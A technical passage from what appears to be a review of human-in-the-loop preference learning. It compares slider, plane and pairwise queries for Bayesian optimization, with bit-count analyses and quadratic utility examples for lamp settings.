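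However, the comparison counts only the number of questions, and answering with a slider takes more effort than choosing between two options. The simulated user also found the best point on every line almost without error, even on oblique lines in 20 dimensions, where a real person would have to judge 20 settings changing at once. The advantage with real people is therefore probably smaller than this gap.

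Coordinate descent may have succeeded because each answer is the best point on the whole line, so the search can jump out of a shallow dip into a deeper one. The theorem does not explain the success, because the six-hump camel function has six local minima. The choice of functions also helped, since the best value of each dimension on Levy and Ackley does not depend on the others. This makes coordinate descent's loss on Ackley surprising, and the missing oblique directions may not be the cause. The budget there allowed only five questions per dimension, which left few chances to correct a poor model. Four functions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

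A further test shows how little a random comparison contributes. Mikkola and colleagues trained the pairwise model on 2,000 random comparisons of the two-dimensional camel function and searched for the configuration that should win the most duels. This took 41 minutes on a desktop-class processor. The result was (0.177, −0.049), about 0.67 away from the true minimum at (0.090, −0.713). Its function value was 0.105, while the true minimum value is −1.032. The centre of the function's usual domain, (0, 0), would have been a slightly better guess, with a value of 0. Random projective queries reached the same accuracy within their first few questions. A pairwise system with a good acquisition rule would not ask 2,000 random questions, so the test is better evidence about random comparisons than about pairwise methods in general.

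### Lines through the best configuration so far

In the 2017 slider method of Koyama and colleagues, each slider joins the model's estimate of the best configuration so far to the configuration with the highest expected improvement, which avoids the search over all lines. If the two are close together, the system lengthens the slider to at least 0.25, in a space where each dimension runs from 0 to 1, so that moving it has a visible effect. The first slider joins two random points.

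This construction puts the old best point on the line, so the person can always compare it with the new candidate. It also takes much less computation, because the system scores single configurations instead of whole lines. But it ignores the points between the two ends, and a line that passes near several moderately promising points could be more useful than one that ends at the most promising point.

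Koyama and colleagues compared the slider with choosing between two options and choosing among four, using a smooth function with a single peak in 2, 6 and 20 dimensions and 20 runs per condition. The slider generally got closer to the peak, and sooner. The methods with fixed options often made no progress for several rounds. They suspect that those methods spent their early questions on the edges of the space, where the model is most uncertain. A slider with one end on the edge still crosses the interior, so the question is still useful. The test probably favoured the slider, though, because the peak lay at the exact centre of the space, where a long slider is likely to pass close by.

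They then asked online workers to match a photograph to a reference image, with three runs per condition, and the slider again did best. Each slider question took longer to answer than a choice question, but less than twice as long, and they estimated that the slider search needed fewer than half as many questions to converge. By that estimate, the slider still saves time, but proportionally less time than questions.

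An even simpler option is to pick the direction at random. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduced LineBO, which optimizes a measured quantity such as the energy of a laser. Each round draws a line through the best point so far and measures along it until the best point on the line is known to within an accuracy ε. A projective query gets that point from the person in one answer, so LineBO's theory gives some idea of what random projective queries could achieve.

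Kirschner and colleagues prove that, with random directions, the gap between the best point found and the true optimum shrinks at least as fast as K^(−2/(dₑ − 1)) from any starting point, up to constants and the error ε. Here K is the number of lines and dₑ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function varies. Halving this bound takes about 6 times as many lines if dₑ is 6, and about 700 times as many if dₑ is 20.

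The second result applies once the search has entered a bowl-shaped region around an optimum, where progress is much faster. If the bowl is equally steep in all directions, a random line removes on average at least 1/d of the remaining gap, where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the gap then takes about 4 lines in 6 dimensions and 14 in 20. Coordinate queries would do better in this special case, because one cycle through the dimensions reaches the bottom of the bowl exactly. The same number of random lines is only guaranteed to shrink the gap to about a third of its size on average.

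In simulations with 100 runs each, the version of LineBO that used coordinate directions did particularly well on the camel and Hartmann functions. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that symmetries in these functions may be the reason. The same symmetries may partly explain why coordinate descent did best on both functions when Mikkola and colleagues used them a year later. On a narrow ten-dimensional peak with heavy noise, Kirschner and colleagues got the best results from lines along an estimated slope. They used that version to tune up to 40 settings on an X-ray laser in Switzerland, and in one test it did better than the experts' previous setting after about 15 minutes.

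Ngo, Ha and colleagues (2024) report in *BOIDS* that LineBO performs worse than recent methods in high dimensions. They suspect this is because it chooses directions at random and searches only one line at each step. Their method follows several points at once and aims each line, with some randomness, towards the best places found so far. To choose among the lines, it draws one function from the posterior and picks the line on which that function reaches its highest value. The method relies on measured values, but this way of choosing a line would work equally well with projective queries.

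### Exoskeleton gaits

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, a method that combines LineBO with preferences. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that walks for its wearer, and the aim was to find the most comfortable gait. Wearers have to walk to try each gait, so they cannot quickly sweep through a line of them. LineCoSpar therefore never asks for the best point on a line, and uses lines only to choose which gaits to try.

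In each round, the system draws a random line through the gait with the highest expected utility and divides it into evenly spaced points. It adds the gaits that already have feedback to these points, samples one utility function from the posterior over the combined set, and has the wearer try the gait where that function is highest. The wearer compares this gait with the previous one and can also suggest a change, such as shorter steps. Using a line keeps the computation small, since a grid with 10 values for each of six settings has a million points, while a set of 10 points on a line plus all earlier gaits and suggestions has at most 68 in the 30th round.

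Tucker and colleagues first ran simulations on the Hartmann functions in three and six dimensions, with 100 runs each. In three dimensions, LineCoSpar found good configurations faster than its predecessor, CoSpar, which was too slow to run in six dimensions. On 100 random six-dimensional functions, LineCoSpar chose high-value configurations after about 20 rounds when the simulated user also suggested changes.

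Six able-bodied volunteers then tried 30 gaits each, which varied in step length, step duration, step width, step height and two angles of the pelvis. Afterwards, they compared the predicted best gait with four random ones, without knowing that this was a new phase of the test. Four volunteers preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. The predicted gait therefore won 20 of 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that the method learned something about most of the volunteers. But a gait can beat random alternatives and still be far from a person's favourite, and the trial included no other method for comparison.

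### A plane in place of a line

In Sequential Gallery, the 2020 successor to the slider, the person searches a diamond-shaped region of a plane instead of a line. Koyama and colleagues centre the diamond on the best configuration so far and put the point with the highest expected improvement at one corner, which fixes one diagonal. For the other diagonal, the system looks for the perpendicular direction that gives the highest expected improvement averaged over 25 points on the plane.

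Averaging differs from the line formula, which scores the best point the person could find. Suppose one plane has an expected improvement of 1 at a single point and 0 at the other 24, while another has 0.05 everywhere. The averages are 0.04 and 0.05, so the rule selects the second plane, even though a person searching the first would probably pick the one good point. Requiring every plane to have the most promising single configuration as a corner reduces this problem.

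The person sees a grid of 25 images spread over the plane and clicks on the best. The grid then zooms in around that image, and the fourth click selects the final configuration. The system records that the person preferred this configuration to the centre and the four corners of the plane.

Koyama and colleagues simulated 50 runs per method on a smooth hill in 5 and 15 dimensions and on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley that is hard to follow, in 10 and 20 dimensions. Planes did better than sliders on all four problems, by a statistically significant margin after every round. Even random planes beat carefully chosen sliders, just as random projective queries beat carefully chosen pairs in simulations by Mikkola and colleagues. Choosing the plane carefully began to make a significant difference only after 1 to 10 rounds, depending on the problem. At that point, a run with a chosen plane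 did better than a run with a random one about 69 to 80% of the time.

These results are again measured in rounds and assume perfect answers, but a plane takes more effort to search than a slider. In a small user study, six people adjusted 12 colour settings in two photographs each. They said they were satisfied in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.4 planes, or about 80 seconds at 14.8 seconds per plane. The study had no slider condition, so it does not show whether planes also save time. The grid also requires people to judge many options at a glance, which works for photographs but not for sounds. Koyama and colleagues expect that searching three or more dimensions at once would take even fewer rounds but make each round too tedious.

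### Local search with pairwise comparisons

Pairwise methods have also improved since 2020. The three that Menn and colleagues introduced in June 2026 address the difficulty of high dimensions by searching near the best configuration so far:

- GIPBO makes as many nearby comparisons as there are dimensions, estimates the direction in which utility rises fastest, and takes a step of fixed length.
- PrefSQP also estimates how the utility curves, which tells it how far to go, and then searches along the resulting line.
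- TuRPBO confines its questions to a box around the best configuration, and enlarges the box after a run of successes and shrinks it after a run of failures.

Menn and colleagues tested them on random smooth functions with 8 to 96 dimensions, on standard test functions with up to 64, and on two simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 settings. A computer made the comparisons, with noise equal to 10% of the function's range. The local methods did best on rugged functions with many dimensions. TuRPBO was the most reliable and reached the best final result on both robots, but PrefSQP did best on the 64-dimensional test function. On very smooth functions, methods that search the whole space remained competitive, and local methods that started from only two random points sometimes got stuck near a poor optimum.

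The number of questions was ten times the number of dimensions, so a six-dimensional problem took 60, which a patient person might answer, but the larger robot took 1,020, on top of 510 random trials to find a starting point. Menn and colleagues leave tests with real people for future work. Other recent pairwise methods change the question. Erarslan and colleagues let people report ties, and a 2026 method by Menn, David Stenger and Sebastian Trimpe handles trials that fail.

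It is still unclear how projective queries compare with the newer methods. Menn and colleagues compared their methods with quasi-random sampling and three global methods that learn from comparisons. They did not include projective queries or LineCoSpar, although the code for both is public. They mention a 2024 slider method by Satoshi Koide and Ayano Okoso but note that it has no public implementation. The results from 2020 and 2026 cannot be compared directly, even on the six-dimensional Hartmann function that both papers use, because the questions, noise and budgets differ. The claim that projective queries need far fewer questions therefore rests on a comparison with a pairwise method from 2017. A fair new test would include TuRPBO and account for the time each type of question takes.

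LineCoSpar takes its lines from LineBO, whose guarantee holds for any effective dimension, including the full one. A low effective dimension makes the search faster, but the user does not have to know or assume that it is low. Menn and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that LineCoSpar assumes a low-dimensional subspace, and they make the same mistake about the projective method. The misreading is understandable, because Tucker and colleagues write that LineCoSpar "exploits low-dimensional structure in the search space". But the method they describe searches along one line at a time, in a new direction each round, and its Gaussian process covers all six gait settings.

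It may be possible to combine local search with projective queries. After PrefSQP computes a direction, it sets the step length by drawing a utility function from the posterior and choosing among 100 points on the line. For a lamp or a photograph, the system could instead turn that line into a slider and let the person pick a point. Menn and colleagues found that three automatic ways of choosing the step performed about equally well, but they did not try asking the person for the best point.

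## How much one answer tells

A person who stops the brightness slider at 0.6 has ranked 0.6 above every other brightness on the line. In this sense, Mikkola and colleagues are right to equate one projective answer with infinitely many pairwise comparisons. But 0.6 wins all of these comparisons, so they don't show whether the person prefers 0.2 to 0.9, or 0.5 to 0.4. Asking the person to compare each of those pairs directly would have revealed this.

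In information theory, an answer with n equally likely outcomes carries log₂ n bits, so a pairwise comparison carries at most 1 bit. Computer sliders usually have a limited number of positions. In *VoiceMe* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2022), for example, people adjusted a synthetic voice until it matched a face, using sliders with 31 positions. One answer on such a slider carries at most log₂ 31, or about 5 bits, while a full ranking of the 31 positions would carry at most log₂(31!), or about 113 bits.

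The number of comparisons needed to replace the slider answer depends on the shape of the utility. If it can have any shape, finding the best of 31 positions takes 30 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single position. These comparisons also reveal part of the order among the losers, so they carry more than 5 bits. If the utility has only one peak, five comparisons are enough. Comparing two neighbouring positions in the middle shows which half contains the peak, and the system can keep halving from there. However, neighbouring positions look almost alike, so a person would often choose the wrong one.

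Mikkola and colleagues also argue that a comparison gives little information in high dimensions because there are so many possible comparisons. With K values per dimension and D dimensions, the number grows as K^(2D), which is 10¹² for ten values in six dimensions. But finding the best configuration does not require knowing the outcome of every comparison. Picking one configuration out of 10⁶ takes about 20 bits, and one out of 10²⁰ takes about 66. The pairwise methods in the 2020 simulations had 100 questions each, which could in principle have provided 100 bits. Their poor results in 20 dimensions must therefore be largely due to the choice of pairs and the model, and not only to the limit of 1 bit per comparison.

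### Allowing for response scatter

The limit of 5 bits assumes that the person would give the same answer every time. To allow for response scatter, suppose that the best point could lie anywhere on a slider of length 1 and that the answers are normally distributed around it. The information in an answer is the uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the best point. The first term is about log₂ 1 = 0, because the answers spread almost evenly over the slider. The second is the entropy of a normal distribution, log₂(√(2πe) × scatter), and √(2πe) is 4.13. An answer therefore carries about

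log₂( 1 / (4.13 × scatter) ) bits.

This gives 2.3 bits for a scatter of 0.05, about as much information as an error-free choice among five positions. For a scatter of 0.1, it gives 1.3 bits, less than an error-free choice among three.

The approximation fails in several cases:

- **Large scatter.** The result turns negative above a scatter of 0.24, which is impossible for information.
- **Very small scatter.** On a slider with 31 positions, the formula exceeds the limit of 5 bits once the scatter falls below about 0.008.
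- **Two favourites.** If half of a person's answers fall close to 0.2 and half close to 0.8, their standard deviation is 0.3 and the formula gives a negative number, although each answer points clearly to one of two places.
- **Earlier knowledge.** If the system's belief about the best point is already a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the scatter, another answer adds only half a bit.

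Repeating a question also adds less information each time. van Rijn and colleagues averaged three people's answers at each step, which divides independent scatter by √3 and so adds 0.8 bits. With a scatter of 0.1, the three answers together give about 2.1 bits, whereas one answer on each of three unrelated sliders would give 3.8. Averaging does, however, also even out differences in taste.

In the 2020 simulations, the computer's answers had almost no scatter. If the scatter was 0.001 (a figure chosen for illustration), each answer carried 7.9 bits, about six times as much as an answer from a person with a scatter of 0.1. A pairwise comparison carries at most 1 bit, however precise the computer is.

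### The same person answering a comparison

A fair test would ask the same person both to choose between two options and to pick the best point on a slider. The softmax model makes this possible because it covers both kinds of choice. For example, a person's utility might fall with the square of the distance from a favourite brightness, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The most informative comparison on this line is between the two ends, because the system learns from the person's choice which half contains the favourite.

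| Response scatter | Slider answer, by the formula | Slider answer, corrected for the ends of the slider | Comparison of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.6 bits | 3.6 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 0.05 | 2.3 bits | 2.4 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.3 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.95 bits |

The correction accounts for answers being limited to the slider's range. With a scatter of 0.1, a second comparison within the chosen half adds about 0.8 bits, so two well-chosen comparisons give the system more information about this line than one slider answer. With a scatter of 0.05, three are needed to give more information than one slider answer.

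Poorly chosen comparisons give far less information. In the earlier lamp example, the person picked the better of two lights 86% of the time for one pair and 58% for another. If both lights in a pair were equally likely to be the better one, an answer gives 0.42 bits for the first pair and 0.02 bits for the second. A poor choice of options affects the slider less, because the person can search the whole line for a good one.

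### What the 2020 likelihood credits

The projective likelihood makes much less of an answer than these figures would justify. The following calculation is independent of the 2020 paper. Without noise, the likelihood scores an answer as exp(−u), where u is the share of the line that the utility function ranks above it. Dividing by the total, 1 − 1/e = 0.632, turns the scores into a probability density for the person's answers. Under this density the average of u is 0.418. If all answers were equally likely before the system knew anything about the utility, the information per answer is

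( −0.418 − ln 0.632 ) / ln 2 = 0.06 bits.

With noise the figure is smaller, because the scores vary less along the line. On the five-notch slider with σ = 0.5, it is 0.03 bits. On this reading of the formula, a person would have to answer about 17 times to provide one bit. All 24 answers in the molecule experiment would provide 1.4 bits, not much more than one good comparison does.

The method can still find the optimum, because the likelihood is always highest for functions that peak where the person stopped. Suppose a careful person stops at 0.5 every time the system repeats the same slider, and the system allows only symmetric utilities whose peak could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its estimate of the peak is 0.5 from the first answer on, but the posterior standard deviation falls below 0.1 only after ten identical answers. With a softmax model set to a scatter of 0.1, that takes about one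 answer.

The system's uncertainty may therefore not be calibrated, meaning that its 90% ranges may not contain the truth 90% of the time. In this example they are too wide. Mikkola and colleagues measured the quality of the best guess, which does not test calibration. Expected improvement and pure exploration both use the uncertainty to choose questions, so overstated uncertainty can lead them to ask about settings that the person has in effect already ruled out. Preferential coordinate descent uses only the best guess, which may be one reason it did best on three of the four test functions.

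### The slider against two and four options

In tests by Koyama and colleagues, the slider did better than a choice between two options or among four, both in simulation and with online workers. The two options were the points that define the slider, so the slider added only the settings between them and, when stretched, a little beyond. The four options came from a related rule that also uses expected improvement.

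In the simulation, the utility was

exp( −‖x − μ‖² / (2 × 0.5²) ),

where μ is the centre of the space, and each run lasted 20 rounds.

The slider leads partly because its answers carry more bits, and partly because each answer immediately gives the search a better configuration, from which the next slider starts. A choice between two ends shows only which half of the line is better. With such choices, the best configuration so far has to be one that the system has already shown as an option, so the search can't improve on it until a later question offers something better.

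The photo-matching test with online workers is weaker evidence than the simulation because it had only three runs per method. Each slider round used the median of at least five workers' answers. For normally distributed answers, this reduces a scatter of 0.1 to about 0.054, so a round would give 2.2 bits instead of 1.3. Workers did each slider task twice, with the ends reversed the second time, and the system discarded pairs of answers that were more than a quarter of the slider apart. A careful worker with a scatter of 0.1 would fail this check about 8% of the time, while someone who picked positions at random would pass it 44% of the time. The results therefore come from the filtered answers of a group, and a single user's answers would probably be noisier.

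### Questions or seconds

Koyama and colleagues estimated that the slider saved time as well as questions, because a slider task took less than twice as long as a choice task. But they timed each task from when the page loaded until the worker submitted the answer, which included reading the instructions and doing the task a second time. Time that both kinds of task share makes the ratio between their totals smaller. For example, if reading takes 15 seconds, a choice 5 and a slider 20, the totals are 20 and 35 seconds, although the slider itself takes four times as long as the choice. The slider could therefore take longer relative to a choice than it did in this test when a user answers one question after another at their own computer.

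Other studies give a rough idea of how much time and effort an answer takes. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports that a pairwise choice took 2.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. It assumes, without measuring, that a slider answer takes twice as much effort, because the user first decides on a direction and then on an amount. The assumption draws on work with a different kind of slider, on which people indicate how strongly they prefer one of two options. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared such a slider with a choice that included an "about equal" button. Users found the choice slightly but consistently easier, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

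If a projective answer takes twice as long as a comparison, the calculation for the single line shows that it provides more bits per second only if the scatter is below about 0.07. This holds for the first question on a line and assumes that the system can choose the most informative comparison.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to count the seconds people spend answering instead of the number of questions. Their system learned to tell positive words from negative ones. It could ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative of several words and label it, or to rank several words and mark where the positive ones end. They timed 83 people on picking and 63 on ranking, and simulated the learning with answers drawn from existing human ratings. The last column of the table multiplies their figures.

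| Question | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs fewer than half as many questions as picking but takes slightly longer overall. Picking from ten words instead of three reduced the error faster per question but more slowly per second, because each extra word added about 0.6 seconds. For ranking, however, ten words gave the most information per second of all the sizes considered.

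A slider has many more than ten positions, but people do not have to study each one separately, because neighbouring positions look similar. Judging a position on a photo filter should therefore take much less effort than judging an item in a list of words. The effort per position would be much greater for settings such as a gait or a piece of music, where each position takes several seconds to try.

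Richer answers may not reduce the number of rounds. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people improve either text summaries or the colours of photographs with one of six interfaces. People had to complete at least four rounds and could then stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20. Ranking several options took longer per round than choosing between two, but the number of rounds did not clearly differ. In the summary task, people who ranked options with ties allowed were more satisfied than those who chose between two (74 against 64 points out of 100), so the extra time may have led to better results rather than an earlier finish. The interfaces used different optimization methods, which makes the cause of any difference harder to identify, and the study did not test a projective slider.

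### Better pairwise questions

Pairwise methods have improved mainly by choosing better pairs. A comparison can give at most 1 bit of information, but many give much less, so choosing better pairs can still help. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for how much a comparison is expected to improve the system's best guess. Earlier work had considered this calculation intractable because it requires working out how the system's belief would change after each possible answer. Choosing pairs with the formula often did better than existing methods in their tests, though they also describe a case where it does poorly.

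In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) construct a pair of options to compare from scratch instead of searching through a list of candidates. They assume that a person has a favourite configuration and prefers options closer to it. They centre the pair on the current estimate of the favourite and separate the options along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. The distance between the options should be moderate, because nearly identical options are hard to tell apart and very different ones may have too little in common to compare reliably.

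Their response model represents this by making the random error grow with the squared distance from the favourite. On a brightness slider with a favourite of 0.4, the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, relative to the error, is then about twice as large as the difference between the two ends and more than three times as large as the difference between 0.49 and 0.51. If people answer like this, the figure of 0.95 bits for comparing the ends is too high, and the slider has a larger advantage than the softmax calculation suggests. Nadagouda and colleagues found that their rule learned faster than random pairs on artificial data and when tuning a simulated robot.

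Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, point out that a popular rule keeps choosing pairs that share no options with earlier ones. Each answer then gives information about the difference between two utilities but not about how that pair compares with the others, so the likelihood is not informative enough to determine the fit. Requiring each new pair to include an old option would solve this but use up questions, so they instead correct the fitted model, and only when its uncertainty about recent comparisons is low. Slider answers on separate lines likewise don't show how the settings on one line compare with those on another.

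No timed study has yet compared these methods, or the local ones of Menn and colleagues, with a projective slider. A system could also use more than one kind of question. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) weigh the expected value of an expert's comparison against the resources it uses, and choose between asking for one and measuring a design directly. Their method needs fewer measurements when comparisons use few resources, and relies on measurements alone when comparisons use many or are noisy. The same approach could choose between a slider and a pair, given the time each takes and the scatter in the user's responses.

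## What a set of answers determines about a preference

Some features of a preference stay hidden no matter how many answers a person gives or how exact they are. For example, two people can answer every coordinate query identically and still disagree about which of two lamp settings is better. It is easiest to separate what the answers determine from what they leave open by starting with a person who has no response scatter. The lamp calculations are independent of the published papers.

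### The conditional optimum and its slope

A coordinate query on brightness returns a conditional optimum, the best brightness given the present warmth. Call it g(x₂), where x₂ is the warmth. If the utility is smooth and the person stops inside the slider's range, a tiny change in brightness makes no difference there, so the derivative of the utility with respect to brightness is zero:

f₁(g(x₂), x₂) = 0.

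This holds at every warmth. Differentiating with respect to warmth gives f₁₁g′ + f₁₂ = 0, so the slope of the conditional optimum is −f₁₂/f₁₁. In general, as dimension j changes, the best value of dimension d changes at the rate

−f_dj / f_dd,

where f_dd is the second derivative of the utility along d and f_dj is the mixed derivative. At a peak f_dd is negative, so the slope has the same sign as f_dj, which measures how much raising j adds to the benefit of raising d. The more sharply the utility peaks along d, the smaller the slope.

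One brightness answer gives the value of g at one warmth, and detecting an interaction requires a second answer at a different warmth. Mikkola and colleagues began each simulation with one coordinate query per dimension, so only later queries could show that the best value in one dimension depends on the value in another.

Scatter in the answers makes slopes harder to measure. If the scatter is 0.1 and the person gives one answer at each of two warmths 0.5 apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.1 × √2 / 0.5 = 0.28. That is enough to detect a slope of 0.8, but putting a slope of 0.2 two standard errors from zero would take about eight answers at each warmth. Asking at the two extremes of warmth would halve the standard error.

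The slope formula fails at the ends of a slider. Suppose the best warmth is 0.4 at brightness 0.6 and falls by 0.8 per unit decrease in brightness. At brightness 0.1 the best warmth is 0. At brightness 0 it would be −0.08, which the lamp cannot produce, so the person answers 0 again. From these two answers, one would wrongly conclude that brightness has no effect on the best warmth. The formula also fails where the best point jumps from one peak to another.

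### One favourite, four preferences

The simplest utility with interactions is quadratic:

f(x) = −½ (x − m)ᵀ A (x − m).

Here m is the favourite, (0.6, 0.4), and A is a symmetric matrix for which the utility falls in every direction away from m. The diagonal entries A₁₁ and A₂₂ describe how fast it falls when only brightness or only warmth changes, and A₁₂ describes the interaction. The best brightness at warmth x₂ is then

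m₁ − (A₁₂/A₁₁)(x₂ − m₂).

*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) uses the same model to recommend products. It describes a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe but might want another in a $200 shoe. A model based on plain distance from the favourite cannot represent this, because it has no off-diagonal entries.

The table compares four people who share the favourite (0.6, 0.4). The last column gives their answers to the oblique query with direction (1, 1) and reference (0, 0).

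| Preference | A₁₁, A₂₂, A₁₂ | Best brightness at warmth 0.4 and 0.9 | Best warmth at brightness 0.6 and 1.0 | Oblique answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, equal importance | 1, 1, 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.50 |
| No interaction, warmth matters more | 1, 4, 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Interaction, equal importance | 1, 1, −0.8 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.72 | 0.50 |
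| Interaction, warmth matters more | 1, 4, −0.8 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.48 | 0.41 |

If the dimensions don't interact, two exact coordinate answers give the favourite, and further coordinate queries add nothing. Coordinate answers never show how much each dimension matters, which can affect the choice when the favourite is unavailable. Suppose the person must choose between (0.6, 0.6), which is too warm, and (0.3, 0.4), which is too dim. If both dimensions matter equally, the losses of utility are 0.02 and 0.045, so the person prefers the light that is too warm. If warmth matters four times as much, the losses are 0.08 and 0.045, so the person prefers the dim one.

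The oblique query separates these two people because its answer, (0.6A₁₁ + 0.4A₂₂)/(A₁₁ + A₂₂), is a compromise that lies closer to the favourite value of the more important dimension. But on this line the answer can only vary between 0.4 and 0.6, so small errors matter. If the person should answer 0.44 but stops 0.02 too low or too high, the estimated importance of warmth will be 9 or 2.3 times that of brightness. A better line starts from (0, 0.4), where the best α is 0.6 for brightness alone and 0 for warmth alone. The two people then answer 0.3 and 0.12, and stopping 0.02 below or above 0.12 gives an estimated ratio of 5 or 3.3.

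Everyone in the table would choose the favourite on any line that passes through it, so their answers would show nothing about how important each setting is to them. Learning the shape of a preference therefore conflicts with finding its peak, because lines through the current best guess show less about trade-offs as that guess gets closer to the favourite.

### Interactions make importance visible

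In the last row of the table, the best brightness rises by 0.8 per unit of warmth, while the best warmth rises by only 0.2 per unit of brightness. Both slopes contain A₁₂, divided by A₁₁ in the first and by A₂₂ in the second, so their ratio is A₂₂/A₁₁ = 4. Coordinate answers therefore do show that warmth matters more than brightness.

The same reasoning works for any number of dimensions. If brightness interacts with warmth, and warmth with contrast, the slopes link the importance of brightness to that of warmth, and the importance of warmth to that of contrast. As long as a chain of interactions connects all dimensions, the full set of conditional optima determines A up to a constant factor. Xu and Davenport find that pairwise comparisons without noise also determine the matrix at best up to a constant factor, which changes neither the favourite nor the ranking.

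If the dimensions fall into groups that do not interact with each other, coordinate answers do not determine the relative importance of the groups. For example, if a molecule's three position settings interacted only with each other, and its three angles did too, coordinate answers would never show how much a small error in position matters compared with a small error in rotation. One well-chosen oblique query that moved and rotated the molecule at once could show this.

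Learning a whole quadratic utility also takes many answers. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) counts D(D + 1)/2 + D unknown numbers in the matrix and the favourite for D dimensions. Excluding the common factor, this leaves 26 for six dimensions and 229 for 20. Each exact answer gives one equation, so the 24 answers in the molecule experiment could not have fully determined even a quadratic utility. Finding only the favourite can take far fewer answers.

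Strong interactions can leave the favourite poorly determined. With unit diagonal entries and A₁₂ = −0.98, the line of best brightness and the line of best warmth nearly coincide, and the favourite is where they cross. If every brightness answer is 0.01 too high, the crossing moves from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.85, 0.65). The person would hardly mind, because this shift lowers utility only about as much as a 0.05 error in brightness alone. At A₁₂ = −1 the lines coincide and every point on them is equally good. Xu and Davenport prove the general version, so they measure an error in the estimated favourite by how much it matters to the user.

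### What repetition adds

A person with response scatter gives the system a further source of information. Under the softmax model, answers scatter less along a dimension that matters more. For a quadratic utility, away from the ends of the slider, the scatter is

1/√(γA_dd),

where γ is 1/s, the inverse of the noise scale. If γ = 100 and the diagonal entries are 1 and 4, the scatter is 0.1 for brightness and 0.05 for warmth. So if the noise is the same in both dimensions, the scatter reveals their relative importance even without any interaction.

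This is an inefficient way to learn the importance ratio. With 20 answers for each setting, an estimated ratio of 4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10, and with five answers each, the interval is 0.4 to 38. If the system already knows the person's favourite, four answers on the oblique line from (0, 0.4) narrow the interval to about 2.7 to 7, provided the person answers oblique queries equally well.

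The assumption of equal noise is also hard to defend. Someone who has trouble seeing differences in warmth will give widely scattered answers on the warmth slider, even if warmth matters a great deal to them. Harrison and colleagues use their noise term to represent errors of perception and thought, and also differences in taste when several people answer. A wide scatter in a group's answers may therefore mean that each person strongly prefers a different setting.

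The interaction between two dimensions can be used to check whether they have the same noise scale. If they do, dividing each slope by the squared scatter of the dimension it predicts should give −γA₁₂ in both directions. With slopes of 0.8 and 0.2 and scatters of 0.1 and 0.05, both results are 80. If both scatters were 0.1, the results would be 80 and 20, which would mean that the noise scale was four times as large for warmth as for brightness. *Sampling strategies for fast updating of Gaussian Markov random fields* (2017) describes the corresponding model in spatial statistics, where the expected value at each location is a linear function of the values at neighbouring locations.

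For utilities of any shape, the complete distribution of answers on every coordinate slider contains much more information than the best points do. *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data* (Dahal and Chattopadhyay, 2026) restates a classical theorem for distributions on a finite grid. If two distributions give every grid point a positive probability and have the same conditional distribution for each variable given all the others, then they are identical. The proof goes from one grid point to another by changing one variable at a time, and multiplies the probability ratios from each step.

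With softmax answers, this recovers γf up to an added constant. Suppose that at warmth 0.2 the person stops at brightness 0.6 three times as often as at 0.4, and that at brightness 0.6 they stop at warmth 0.4 twice as often as at 0.2. Then γf is higher at (0.6, 0.4) than at (0.4, 0.2) by ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6. In a direct comparison of these two points, which the person was never asked to make, they should choose (0.6, 0.4) six times out of seven.

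In practice, a system could collect only the central part of these distributions. With a normal scatter of 0.1, a position 0.4 from the best point is about 3,000 times less likely than the best point, so the person would almost never stop there. The result also depends on the softmax model, because all the information about strength of preference comes from the frequencies of errors. Dahal and Chattopadhyay also stress that an arbitrary collection of such conditional distributions may not fit any joint distribution. If a person's answers on different sliders conflict in this way, no single utility explains them.

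### What the prior has to fill in

Even complete answers leave the absolute level of utility unknown, and they cannot separate its scale from the noise. A person who dislikes every setting of the lamp can give the same answers as someone who would be happy with any of them. The answers therefore cannot show whether the lamp is worth buying, or whether one person cares more about light than another.

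Exact answers also leave many settings unranked. Suppose a person chooses brightness 0.6 when warmth is fixed at 0.2, and again when warmth is fixed at 0.8. These two lines never meet, so the answers don't show which of the two chosen settings the person prefers. Both settings lie on the line where brightness is fixed at 0.6 and warmth varies, but if the person chooses warmth 0.4 on that line, we learn only that they prefer this new setting to both earlier ones. Two answers can be ranked directly only when one lies on the line from which the other was chosen.

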